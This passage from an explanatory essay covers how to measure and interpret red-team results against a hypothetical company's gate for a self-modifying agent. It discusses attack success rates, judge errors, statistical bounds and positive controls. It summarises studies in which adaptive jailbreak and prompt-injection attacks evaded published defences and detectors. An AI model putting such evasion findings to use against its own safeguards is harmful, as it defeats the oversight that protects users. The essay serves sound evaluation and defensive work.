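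The useful changes in the test should be ones that a cautious gate might refuse, since almost any gate would accept a corrected spelling mistake. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) created a known improvement by starting an agent with a harmful instruction, so that deleting it was bound to help. A gate that kept any change with a higher score on 40 problems found the improvement in most runs, but 30–42% of the changes it accepted brought no real gain. A stricter statistical test accepted only the improvement. When the planted instruction did less damage, the stricter test captured a gain of 0.14 out of a possible 0.18, so its caution lost only a small part of the improvement.

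With more evidence, a strict gate can accept more good updates without being loosened. In simulations for *Evidence-Governed Adoption*, a strict gate with an unbiased evaluator accepted 53% of good updates at a sample size of 5,000 and all of them at 20,000. It accepted no harmful updates at either sample size. A naive gate accepted every good update at both sizes, but when the evaluator was strongly over-optimistic, it let in a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs.

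### When two success rates can be compared

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A higher rate for the new treatment wouldn't show that it was better, even in a larger trial.

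The success criteria determine which outcomes count toward the success rate. If one of Tern's reports counts every harmful change that the gate accepts and another counts only forbidden payments, the first will normally give a higher rate for the same gate.

The distribution of goals is the mix of harms that the testers attempt. A gate might stop every attempt to widen the agent's permissions and half of the attempts to plant false refund rules. The overall share of attempts that succeed could then be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of each kind the testers make.

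The conditions cover the attacker's access, time, budget and number of tries. A rate from testers who had the gate's source code isn't comparable with one from testers who didn't, unless the comparison is meant to measure how much the code helped.

Two tests that aim to measure the same quantity may not actually measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that tested chatbots with 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judge that complying would clearly have broken the provider's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence that a chatbot is unsafe.

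### One try or the best of many

The number of tries is an easy condition to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two ways of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the experimenters generated 392 responses to each request, had a program pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that one succeeded. For the second, they generated a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

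1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

So the gap between 89% and 31% could come largely from repetition. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent another study's 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each without disguising them. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 specially designed attack methods had reached 88%, also counting any success in about 50 tries. Different judges scored the two results, but the figures suggest that much of the attack method's success came from repeated tries.

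Tern's results can also be scored by attempt or by campaign. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a campaign of 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Both figures describe the same gate, but a newspaper would probably quote only the one its source supplied.

The calculation also assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose attempts at one goal in 20 always succeed and attempts at the other 19 never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but 20 tries at one randomly chosen goal have only a 5% chance of producing at least one success. If the attacker picks a new goal at random for each try, the chance is 64% again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as separate cases for this reason. Tern should therefore publish the goal and result of every attempt, so that readers can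 work out whichever rate they need.

To measure how reliable an attack is, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a success only if every try works. With a 50% chance per try and three independent tries, at least one succeeds 88% of the time and all three succeed 13% of the time. An attacker who needs one large payment cares about the first figure, while someone building an attack to reuse cares more about the second.

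### Errors by the judge

The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For Tern's main outcome, the judge can be a short program that reads the bank records, because identifying a payment of €120 without approval requires little interpretation. Other outcomes, such as whether a new instruction is harmful, need more judgement, and testers often use a language model to assess them.

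In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same responses from two models. A person also labelled 1,040 of the responses and found success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, which is no real difference. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable, and another rated the second as more vulnerable. Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm. For example, a model asked for fake news may write an obvious joke, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The success rate also depended on the threshold. It was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

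Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

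False alarms distort the results most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple text-matching judges recognise about 90% of successes and wrongly flag about 30% of failures. If Tern made 600 attempts and six succeeded, such a judge would report about 184 successes, of which five or six were real. Somebody has to check the reported successes by hand, along with a sample of the reported failures, since a judge can also miss real successes.

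Human judges disagree as well. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses, and their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its AI judge, but those percentages divide the errors by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the real violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses. Error rates should be reported with their denominators, because the judge was less reliable than it looks from the percentages alone.

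A judge can be checked by giving it cases with known answers, unmarked and mixed in with the real ones. Tern's referee could include a payment of €50.00, one of €50.01, a large payment with valid approval, and a refusal that repeats the attacker's words. Missed successes and failures scored as successes should be counted separately for each gate and each type of attack, because error rates can vary between categories. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI judge was tested on 600 attempts labelled by people and missed 24% of the successes overall, with 33% missed in biology and 11% in hacking.

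Ganesan used known cases to test the program that assessed the Infinity Machine's claims to have found planets. The program's final version accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates and none of 80 invented ones. It was strict, missing about a fifth of the real cases, and readers can allow for that when interpreting its results.

Reading the judge's explanations is another easy check. In 14% of the explanations they sampled, Tayebati and colleagues found that their AI judges had marked agents down for harmless use of the harness's own tools. After the researchers added an instruction to treat those tools neutrally, the share fell to 0.17%.

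### A score that pointed the wrong way

The Infinity Machine's reversed score is an example of an error that ordinary known cases don't catch. In its second unattended run, the machine looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The scorer gave 1 to the first number in a task's range and 0 to the last. The agent that set up the task assumed the opposite and wrote the range as 186 to 175, so 186 comparisons scored 1 and 175 scored 0.

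As a result, a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the existing record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364.

Several checks followed, and each tested something else. The core confirmed that the scorer gave the right values for known networks, but not that better networks scored higher. A second agent tested the scorer with 23 invalid solutions, and it rejected them all. This agent assumed the range worked as intended and reported a score of 0.545 for the record. A third agent confirmed the final network with its own checker, without seeing the scorer. The agent that wrote the report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 didn't match but didn't find out why.

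The mistake did no harm, because no agent found a valid network with fewer than 180 comparisons. One agent built a network with 179, but it left one pattern of inputs unsorted. If that network had worked, the search would have scored it as worse than earlier solutions. The last stages pick the highest-scoring solution, so it would have stayed in the archive unreported. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work.

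His remedy is to check that cases known to have better values also get higher scores. Tern can do this by running three versions of the agent with a clear ranking through its gate, for example one that loses every second complaint, the current one, and one with a known bug fixed. If the scores don't match that ranking, Tern can postpone the attacks.

### Discovery or measurement

Some researchers doubt that red teams should produce success rates at all. Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking and object to treating it as a hunt for as many successful attacks as possible. A 2024 workshop paper, *Red Teaming*, concludes that researchers generally shouldn't compare success rates across times, settings or systems. On this view, an exercise is valuable for the weaknesses it finds and for explaining how they arose. A team that finds one way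 to empty the account helps Tern more than a team that finds five ways to overpay by a euro, although its success rate may be lower.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming is of this kind and needs no numbers. They argue that measurement is also possible, provided testers design for it from the start by defining success, choosing goals that represent the harms in question, fixing the conditions and checking the judge on each system. Testers often can't repair a comparison afterwards because they didn't record enough detail.

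The same attempts rarely work well both for finding weaknesses and for measuring how often attacks succeed. A team looking for weaknesses should abandon an attack that is going nowhere and work on one that nearly succeeded, but its success rate then depends on its hunches. To measure a rate, a team has to carry out all the attempts it planned, including the dull ones.

Testing Tern's January claim requires only discovery, since a single payment disproves it. If Tern later wants to know whether gate 3.2 is better than gate 3.1, it will need a second exercise with the same goals, access and number of tries for both. The testers should be new to both gates, because a team that had spent three weeks on 3.1 would bring what it learned to 3.2.

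## How much it proves when no attack succeeds

Suppose Tern's testers submit 300 harmful changes to gate 3.1, once each, and the gate accepts none. This result is strong evidence that the gate doesn't often accept harmful changes, but only weak evidence that it never does.

### An upper bound on the pass rate

Let p be the gate's pass rate, the share of harmful changes of the kind being tested that it would accept in the long run. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next, the gate rejects all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A gate with a 5% pass rate would reject 300 attempts in a row in about one in five million tests, while a gate with a 0.1% pass rate would do so in 74% of tests.

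By convention, testers rule out every pass rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 attempts, this comes to 0.99%, or about 1%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. The cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on so little data.

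The rule of three approximates the 95% bound as 3/n. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 300 attempts the rule gives 1%, and it works well for any n above 30.

The 95% means that if Tern repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the bounds it calculated would be above the true pass rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular gate's pass rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what Tern knew about the gate beforehand.

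If the judge misses 24% of successes, as one AI judge mentioned earlier did, the bound rises to 1.3%. The bound also applies to only one version of the gate. If attempt 120 had succeeded and Tern had patched the gate, the remaining 180 rejections would give a bound of 1.7% for the patched version.

Rerunning old attacks after a patch adds little evidence that a system is secure. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build checkers for the output of untrusted programs. The researchers planted 61 flaws, in six classes, designed to get false claims approved. The system's gates accepted 14 of them at first and none after repairs. The repairs targeted those flaws, so the rerun was mostly a regression test.

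Even at a true pass rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of success, as calculated earlier. To limit that chance to 5%, Tern would need a pass rate of about 0.05%, and establishing that bound would take about 5,800 clean attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how repeating requests to Llama 2 7B changes the result, as Chouldechova and colleagues had done. When they sent 50 undisguised harmful requests once each, none succeeded under any of three scoring methods, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 5.8%. When they sent each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of the responses were incoherent and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

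### Thirty variants of the same idea

The 300 changes are probably not independent. Suppose they consist of ten ideas with 30 variants each. One idea might be to raise the refund limit, and another to treat a customer's message as staff approval. A gate that rejects the first variant of an idea will probably reject the others for the same reason, so the later variants add little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains for tests of language models. It equals

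1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of attempts per idea and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between ideas. If ρ is 1, all variants of an idea have the same outcome. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9. Tern's 300 attempts are then worth about 300/3.9 ≈ 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.8%.

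Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cautions that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur prefers methods that model the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial model, in which each idea has its own pass rate. For Tern's numbers, that model gives a bound of about 2.2%, so the figure of 77 is too pessimistic here and the original bound of 1% is too optimistic.

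A correlation of 0.1 is mild. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, measured 0.171 among responses to the same prompt, so its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 and a design effect of about 40. If Tern's variants were that strongly correlated, all 300 would provide about as much information as 11 independent attempts.

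Tern can't estimate the correlation when no attack succeeds, because every attempt has the same outcome. It could use a value from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded, or publish the bound for several plausible values. Using more ideas would be better. With 100 ideas, three variants of each, and the same correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts would be equivalent to 250 independent ones.

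### Why a campaign counts as one trial

An adaptive attacker's attempts depend on one another even more, since each builds on the last. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a program that searches automatically for software flaws ignores the results of earlier tests, statisticians can treat its tests as independent. A program that learns from those results is supposed to become more likely to find a flaw as it goes on, so its tests don't share a single success rate.

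Kaur counts an entire campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, follows the same rule and adds that results from campaigns with different budgets are not comparable.

Suppose Tern's 300 attempts had come from ten adaptive campaigns of 30 attempts each. Then n is 10, and the 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%, so Tern could not rule out that one campaign in four would succeed.

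This bound applies to a campaign of 30 attempts, while the 1% bound applies to a single attempt. An attacker who makes 30 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, also succeeds about 26% of the time. Counting by campaign therefore gives Tern an equally tight bound on how often an attacker with 30 attempts would succeed, but Tern can no longer make a claim about single attempts or longer campaigns. If attempts were independent, the bound for a campaign of 60 would be 45%. An attacker who learns might do much better in the second half than in the first, and Tern can't tell from ten campaigns of 30 how much better.

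If all 30 campaigns in the planned January test fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate will be 9.5%. Each campaign consists of 20 attempts, and treating all 600 attempts as independent trials would lower the bound to 0.5%. Kaur considers counting attempts this way the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

The campaigns also have to be independent, so each one must start with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Tern has four testers for 30 campaigns, and testers can't forget what they learned in earlier campaigns. If the results of campaigns by the same tester have a correlation of 0.1, the 30 give about as much information as 18 independent campaigns, and the bound is roughly 15%. AI attackers can start afresh more easily, as long as they have no memory or shared folder that carries notes between campaigns.

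### How far a clean result should change Tern's mind

An upper bound rules out some pass rates, but it doesn't show how much more Tern should trust the gate. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of the observed result if the gate is weak divided by its chance if the gate is sound. Multiplying the earlier odds that the gate is weak by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the result is worthless as evidence.

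If a weak gate has pass rate w and a sound one has pass rate s, the ratio for n rejections in a row is

((1 − w)/(1 − s))ⁿ.

Kaur's main example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It compares a model with a harm rate of 0.1% to one with a rate of 0.05%. The first would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the second 77% of the time. Because both would usually pass, a pass does little to distinguish them. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance after 520 harmless responses.

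If Tern's 300 rejections are treated as independent, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.22 for rates of 1% and 0.5%. Starting from 50%, the chance that the gate has the higher rate falls to 18%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 46%.

Kaur also works out how many clean attempts a given claim requires. The table compares each rate with half that rate.

| What a clean result would then permit | Attempts needed at 1% | At 0.1% |
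|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 |
| A gate with the higher rate would have passed less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 |

Tern's 300 attempts are just enough to support the first two claims at 1%. If many of the attempts are similar variants, so that the 300 count as only about 77, they don't support even the first claim.

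Tern should demand more evidence when the stakes are higher. Under Kaur's rule, the ratio must fall to 1 divided by the product of two numbers: the odds before testing that the system is unsafe, and how many times as bad it is to release an unsafe system as to delay needlessly. If a bad release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds start out even, the ratio has to fall to 0.01, which takes 915 attempts at 1%. If Tern already had good reason to think the odds were one to ten, the ratio would only have to fall to 0.1, which takes 458 attempts.

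The strength of the evidence also depends on which pass rates are compared. Gates with pass rates of 1% and 0.5% are hard to tell apart, but 300 rejections favour a gate that accepts practically nothing harmful over a 1% gate by about 20 to 1. A report that gives a likelihood ratio should therefore state both rates.

Testing for rare failures soon takes an impractical number of attempts. Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 attempts, a clean result from a fixed set of tests can't halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. More sensitive scoring can help, because the relevant rate is that of whatever the testers count. Tern could count near misses, such as harmful changes that only one of the gate's rules rejected. These would be more common than successful attacks, but Tern would have to show that near misses predict them.

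### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that whether one successful attack carries more weight than any number of failed ones depends on how common successful attacks are. In the example with 520 prompts and success rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single successful attack is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5, while a clean result divides them by 1.3.

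If the two possible failure rates are instead 0.2% and 0.1%, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does. It divides the odds that the system has the higher rate by 1.7, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.2. A system with the higher rate would fail about once in 520 attempts on average, so a clean result would be mildly surprising and one failure would not.

Kaur's figures show that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This comparison needs some care because both results favour a lower rate. In 520 attempts, a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, and one with half that rate between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than Tern would expect at either rate, so it also favours the lower one.

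All of this concerns how often a system fails. Kaur treats the question of whether it can fail at all separately. A reproduced failure proves that it can, but a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that it can't. Tern's January claim falls under this second question, because a single forbidden payment would disprove it.

### How good the red team is

The pass rate depends on the attackers as well as the gate. Kaur accounts for this with two rates for the red team, the chance that a campaign succeeds if the gate is weak and the chance that it succeeds if the gate is sound. The gap between them determines the red team's discrimination, its ability to tell weak gates from sound ones.

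If a team would succeed against 90% of weak gates and 10% of sound ones, it would fail against 10% of weak gates and 90% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A gate that was equally likely to be weak or sound before the campaign now has a 10% chance of being weak. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. The test that compared rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

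The next table compares this team with three others. The rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real red team attacking gates.

| Success against weak gates | Success against sound gates | Evidence from one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | None |
| 5% | 1% | 0.06 bits |

A high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team's failure informative. A team in the third row usually gets in, but it might rely on a method that has nothing to do with the gate's quality, such as stealing an approver's password. When it fails, Tern learns only that the theft didn't work. The team in the last row rarely breaks anything, so Tern should have expected it to fail whether or not the gate was good.

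Ten failed campaigns by the team in the first row would divide the odds by more than three billion. This is consistent with the 26% bound from ten campaigns, because the odds compare only a gate that 90% of campaigns would break with one that 10% would break. Ten failures favour the 10% gate over one that 20% of campaigns would break by only about three to one.

### The need for a positive control

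The only way to learn how often a red team would succeed against a weak gate is to let it attack one, which is the main purpose of a positive control. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The upper bound accounts for the number of patients or attempts, but it assumes that the researchers would have noticed any side effect or successful attack.

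*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested four AI models, in 400 runs, against a system known to be weak. The least successful, a Qwen model, fully exploited it in 25% of its runs, and the most successful, Gemini Flash-Lite, in 85%. If a sound system is never exploited, a failed run by the Gemini model divides the odds that a system is weak by 6.7, while a failed run by the Qwen model divides them by only 1.3. Newer models would presumably do better, but for any attacker, how much a failed attack proves depends on how often that attacker succeeds against weak systems.

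Claude succeeded in only 61% of its runs, partly because the test software didn't retry when the model's servers were overloaded. The success rate depends on the whole set-up, so Tern should measure it with the same testers, tools and budget as in the real test.

A positive control also reveals broken tests. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program that checks bundles of evidence and rejects false ones. Hill deleted the program's reasons for rejection one at a time and reran the existing tests after each deletion. The tests still passed after 75 of 112 deletions. In a later run, two tests were already failing on the unmodified program, so each of the 119 deletions counted as caught, whether or not it had caused a failure. Hill's tool now runs the tests on the unmodified program first and stops if any fail.

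A gate can also fail silently. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* describes a gate that used a language model to score sets of training data. It was supposed to give lower scores when a few sources dominated, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, whatever the imbalance, and reported no error. The researchers recommend testing a gate by removing the property it is meant to measure and checking that the score changes.

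### Planting a weakness in a copy of the gate

Tern can build a positive control by weakening a copy of gate 3.1 in its replica, using the gate's rules to decide what to weaken. For instance, a weakened copy of Ganesan's gate could lack the limit on lost score or the limit on cost. Hill's method is a good model because it goes through every rejection rule in turn. If Tern's staff picked the weaknesses themselves, they might choose the ones that any red team would find.

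The referee could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the copy.** The unmodified copy should give the same verdicts as the real gate on a set of ordinary changes.
2. **Weaken one rule per copy.** Two weaknesses in one copy would make it unclear which of them the testers found.
3. **Confirm that the weakness is real.** The weakened copy should accept a harmful change that the original rejects, and the forbidden payment should follow in a fresh session. Otherwise, a second rule may still be blocking the attack.
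4. **Hide the weak copies.** The testers receive weakened and unmodified copies under neutral names, with the access and budget of the real test.
5. **Clean up.** The referee deletes the weakened copies and every version of the agent that changed itself under them.

Suppose the testers break into nine of ten weakened copies. Their estimated success rate against weak gates is then about 90%, but with only ten copies, the 95% lower bound is 61%. If they would also succeed against 10% of sound gates, a failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the gate is sound using the 90% rate, but only 1.2 bits using the 61% rate. Tern should report both bit values.

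If the testers can't break into any of the weakened copies, their failure against the real gate means very little. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build harnesses for coding agents, counts a test as failed if the positive control it depends on fails, even when the harness passed the test. For Tern, recording "no result" would be fairer, since the fault lies with the testers or the set-up and the gate may be fine.

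The success rate against sound gates is harder to measure because no gate is known to be sound. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on the rate, which can only understate the evidence. Tern can measure one part of the rate with a copy that refuses every change, because any success the testers report against that copy must be a scoring error.

Tern should also find out why the gate rejected the 300 changes. *Doc2Harness* describes a harness that should block links to files outside its workspace. A harness that blocks all links passes that test, but it also blocks legitimate ones. For each of its ten ideas, Tern can write a harmless change of about the same size and cost. If the gate rejects the harmless change too, it may have rejected the harmful one for a reason other than harm. The one self-written change that Ganesan's gate graded failed on cost alone. If all 300 of Tern's harmful changes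 were also too expensive, the exercise would not have tested the rules that a cheaper harmful change would face.

Testers who break into every weakened copy of Tern's gate have shown that they can find the hole left by a deleted rule, but they may still overlook a danger for which the gate never had a rule. Hill had found four ways by hand to get false evidence accepted. Three got around rules whose deletion the tests also failed to detect. The fourth was possible because nobody had written the necessary rule, and deleting existing rules can't expose a missing one.

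### Attackers don't choose at random

Every calculation above assumes that the red-team trials represent future attacks. The equivalent assumption is often reasonable in a medical trial, because the patients resemble later patients and nobody deliberately gives the drug to the people it would harm most.

The assumption can also be reasonable for accidents. The agents with the Self-Healing Harness accidentally wrote hundreds of damaging fixes. If Tern drew its 300 harmful changes at random from those its own agent had proposed in normal work, a bound of 1% would be a fair guide to the next few weeks. The bound would become less reliable as the agent changed and began to propose different things.

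The assumption fails when an attacker deliberately looks for harmful changes that the gate accepts. Suppose gate 3.1 always accepts one kind of harmful change, which makes up one in 10,000 of the changes that Tern's testers would think of. A random sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time, and the 1% bound would still be correct for changes chosen the way the testers choose them. But an attacker who knew about this kind of change would succeed on the first try. Attackers who study a defence have broken many that had looked secure in fixed tests.

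Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in later use unless some assumption connects the two, because the failures may be concentrated in cases that were rare in the test. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from ordinary chatbot users. The harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This doesn't show that the harmful requests are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

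In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that failing to find a dangerous use is good evidence against misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding one. In one test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with its own specialists.

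Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers because they have more access. Tern's testers, for example, have the gate's code and thresholds, which an ordinary customer doesn't. If the code leaks, the testers lose that advantage over anyone who gets it, and the same 300 rejections become weaker evidence that the gate would stop those people.

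## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Suppose Tern takes 200 attacks from published research and submits them to gate 3.1, which stops every one. Tern's managers might reason as follows:

1. The gate stopped all 200 attacks.
2. Those attacks represent what an adversary would try.
3. So the gate is robust against that adversary.

The test establishes only the first statement. The second is an assumption, and it is usually false if the adversary can see the gate or learn from its refusals. The people who wrote the 200 attacks did not know about gate 3.1. An attacker who has read the gate's rules will skip changes that the rules obviously catch and look for a harmful change they don't cover. Without the rules, an attacker can learn much the same thing, more slowly, by submitting changes and noting which the gate refuses. Either way, the attacks depend on the gate, so a list written beforehand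 is unlikely to represent them.

The gate's developers may also have read the list. If they wrote a rule for each published attack, a perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but it is little evidence that the gate would stop an attack that isn't on the list.

### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the rates rose above 90% for most of the defences when attackers adapted to each one.

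Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. All the attackers repeatedly made an attempt, looked at the result and revised the attack. Most were computer programs, but Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions so that the model prioritises them. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but a search program that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search program 96%. Four other defences were detectors that screen text before the model acts on it. The search program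 evaded three of them in over 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%.

A defence called MELON depends partly on secrecy. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from learning from failed attempts, which secrecy would not have prevented.

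On a selected group of tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The human figure doesn't measure how often a single person would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They gave their attackers ample computing power, chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and let some attackers see a detector's confidence scores. They also followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Someone who copies an old attack from the internet would do much worse, and the researchers accept that detectors are useful against such people. But the study shows that, for most of the 12 defences, the fixed attacks did not represent what a capable adversary would try.

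These defences and the more recent studies described below concern jailbreaks and prompt injection, not gates for self-modifying systems, so applying the results to gates is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for a gate in which a language model reads each proposed change and decides whether it is harmful, because such a gate closely resembles a detector. It is weaker for a gate with numerical limits on test scores and cost, because persuasive wording cannot get a change past such limits. Attacks on a gate can also be slow and expensive. Testing one change cost the Infinity Machine $5.50, while sending another message to a chatbot costs almost nothing. Still, an attacker can work out a numerical limit from a series of refusals, and a few thousand dollars would pay for hundreds of attempts.

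### How large the gap is

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences against prompt injection. For each defence, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attack programs. With one small language model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

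Part of this gap may come from how the cases were chosen rather than from adaptation. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable. A fixed attack would probably have done better on those 40 as well.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of harmful requests for fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested how well Llama Guard 3, a model that screens messages for harmful content, protected the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the testers sent the requests directly, the guard cut the success rate from 25.9% to 2.8%, stopping about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It helped much less against two adaptive attack programs, cutting the success rate from 98.0% to 97.9% for one and from 50.0% to 39.9% for the other.

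The choice of model mattered more than the guard. The same two adaptive programs succeeded 16% to 30% of the time against two other models with no added defence.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models. It covers four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges reviewed every apparent success. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves.

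He and colleagues also propose a defence, which kept all six adaptive programs below 10%. Le and colleagues propose another, which held the two programs that had beaten Llama Guard 3 to 17.8% and 7.8%. These results deserve more trust than a clean score on a fixed list of messages, because the designers let the attackers respond. But the six attack programs are themselves a fixed list of methods that the designers chose. Nasr and colleagues regard surviving automated attackers as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

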